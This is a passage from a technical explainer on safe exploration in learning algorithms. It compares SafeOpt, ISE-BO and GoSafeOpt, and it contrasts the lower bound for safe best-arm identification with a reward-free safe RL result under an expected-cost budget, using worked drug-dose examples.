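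A version of the same optimizer that stayed within the certified set, with no built-in incentive to enlarge it, did about as well as ISE-BO when one function served as both reward and safety score, but very poorly when the two functions were independent. With a shared function, the edge of the safe set is often a promising place to search, so the optimizer enlarges the set while looking for high reward. This rarely happens with independent functions, so some trials must be used only to expand the set.

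ISE-BO is another case where a worst-case bound is a poor guide to actual exploration speed. With the values used above for SafeOpt and predicted scores of up to 2, the bound for ISE-BO's exploration rule exceeds 10²⁰ trials, compared with 700,000 for SafeOpt. Yet the two methods explore at about the same speed in experiments.

### Crossing an unsafe gap

None of these selection rules can take the learner across a band of unsafe settings to a better safe region. GoSafe can, because a backup policy interrupts trials that go wrong, but it searches over pairs of policies and starting states, and the number of pairs grows rapidly with the number of state variables. GoSafeOpt, which Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes this approach practical for larger systems such as a robot arm.

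It alternates between local and global search. The local search expands the certified region much as SafeOpt does and stores the states that the machine passed through on safe trials. The policies from those trials can later serve as backups in nearby states. The global search tries a policy outside the certified region and monitors the state. If the machine strays too far from the stored states, a backup takes over and the learner records the attempt as a failure. If the trial finishes without intervention, the learner has a new safe starting point beyond the gap and can expand from there.

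GoSafeOpt can find a better final policy, but it may need more trials because some of its global attempts are interrupted. When no fast backup exists, as with a drug dose, the learner has to accept the lower optimum.

### When the cost is unavoidable

Better selection rules cannot eliminate the extra trials that safety requires, at least for some problems. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2022) studied one such problem in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*. A learner must find the best of several options, such as the drug that works best at its highest safe dose, without ever giving an unsafe dose. They proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of trials needed when both the benefit and the side effects grow linearly with the dose. The lower bound includes the trials usually needed to compare the options, plus additional trials to locate the safety threshold.

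A standard calculation shows why checking safety can slow exploration. Suppose measurements of a safety score have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner may be wrong with probability 0.01. If the true score is 0.05 above the threshold, any method needs at least about 30 measurements on average to establish that it is above. If the true score is only 0.01 above, it needs about 750. A learner that ignores safety and only compares benefits doesn't need to establish this, and it can finish after a few trials if one drug is far better than the others.

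Starting cautiously slows exploration further, because low doses are less informative. Suppose side effects rise by 0.5 per unit of dose and must not exceed 1, so the highest safe dose is 2. The learner starts at a dose of 0.2. After 25 trials, its estimate of the rise per unit has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the estimate is exactly right and the learner allows a margin of two standard deviations, it must plan for a rise of 0.7 per unit, which limits the dose to 1.43. Another 25 trials at that dose raise the limit to 1.89. Starting at a dose of 2 would have reduced the standard deviation to 0.01 in the first 25 trials. Reaching the same precision at a dose of 0.2 would take 2,500 trials.

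Huang, Yang and Liang (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*. In reward-free learning, the learner explores before it is given a task, and its data must be good enough to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward specified later. The paper's algorithms satisfy the safety constraint throughout exploration with high probability. Up to constant factors, they need no more episodes than the best earlier guarantees for reward-free learning without a constraint.

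Both results are correct because they rest on different assumptions, including the form of the constraint. The drug trial has a limit that every dose must respect. Huang and colleagues limit the expected total cost of an episode, and they assume a known baseline policy that stays below the limit with some slack. Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline costs 6, and no policy can cost more than 100. In each episode, the learner can then follow an unknown policy with probability 1/24, because the expected cost is at most 6 + 94/24 ≈ 9.9.

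Even this crude scheme multiplies the number of episodes by only 24, however small ε is. As the model improves, the learner can certify exploratory policies directly and no longer needs to limit their use.

A budget on expected cost also lets the learner move gradually from the baseline to any other safe policy without exceeding the budget. If two policies stay within the budget, so does any random mixture of them, because its expected cost lies between theirs. When the limit applies to every trial instead, mixing two safe settings does not help the learner cross the unsafe settings between them.

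The two problems also differ in how much the learner must find out even without a safety constraint. Reward-free learning already needs a lot of data, because the learner must understand the dynamics well enough for every possible task. It can use the same data to predict whether each policy is safe, so checking safety takes little extra data. Identifying the best drug can take much less data, in which case locating the threshold may account for most of the trials.

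The drug result is a lower bound, so under its assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the slowdown. Huang and colleagues instead compare their algorithms' guarantee with the best known guarantees for unconstrained algorithms, and a better unconstrained algorithm could have a stronger guarantee than theirs.
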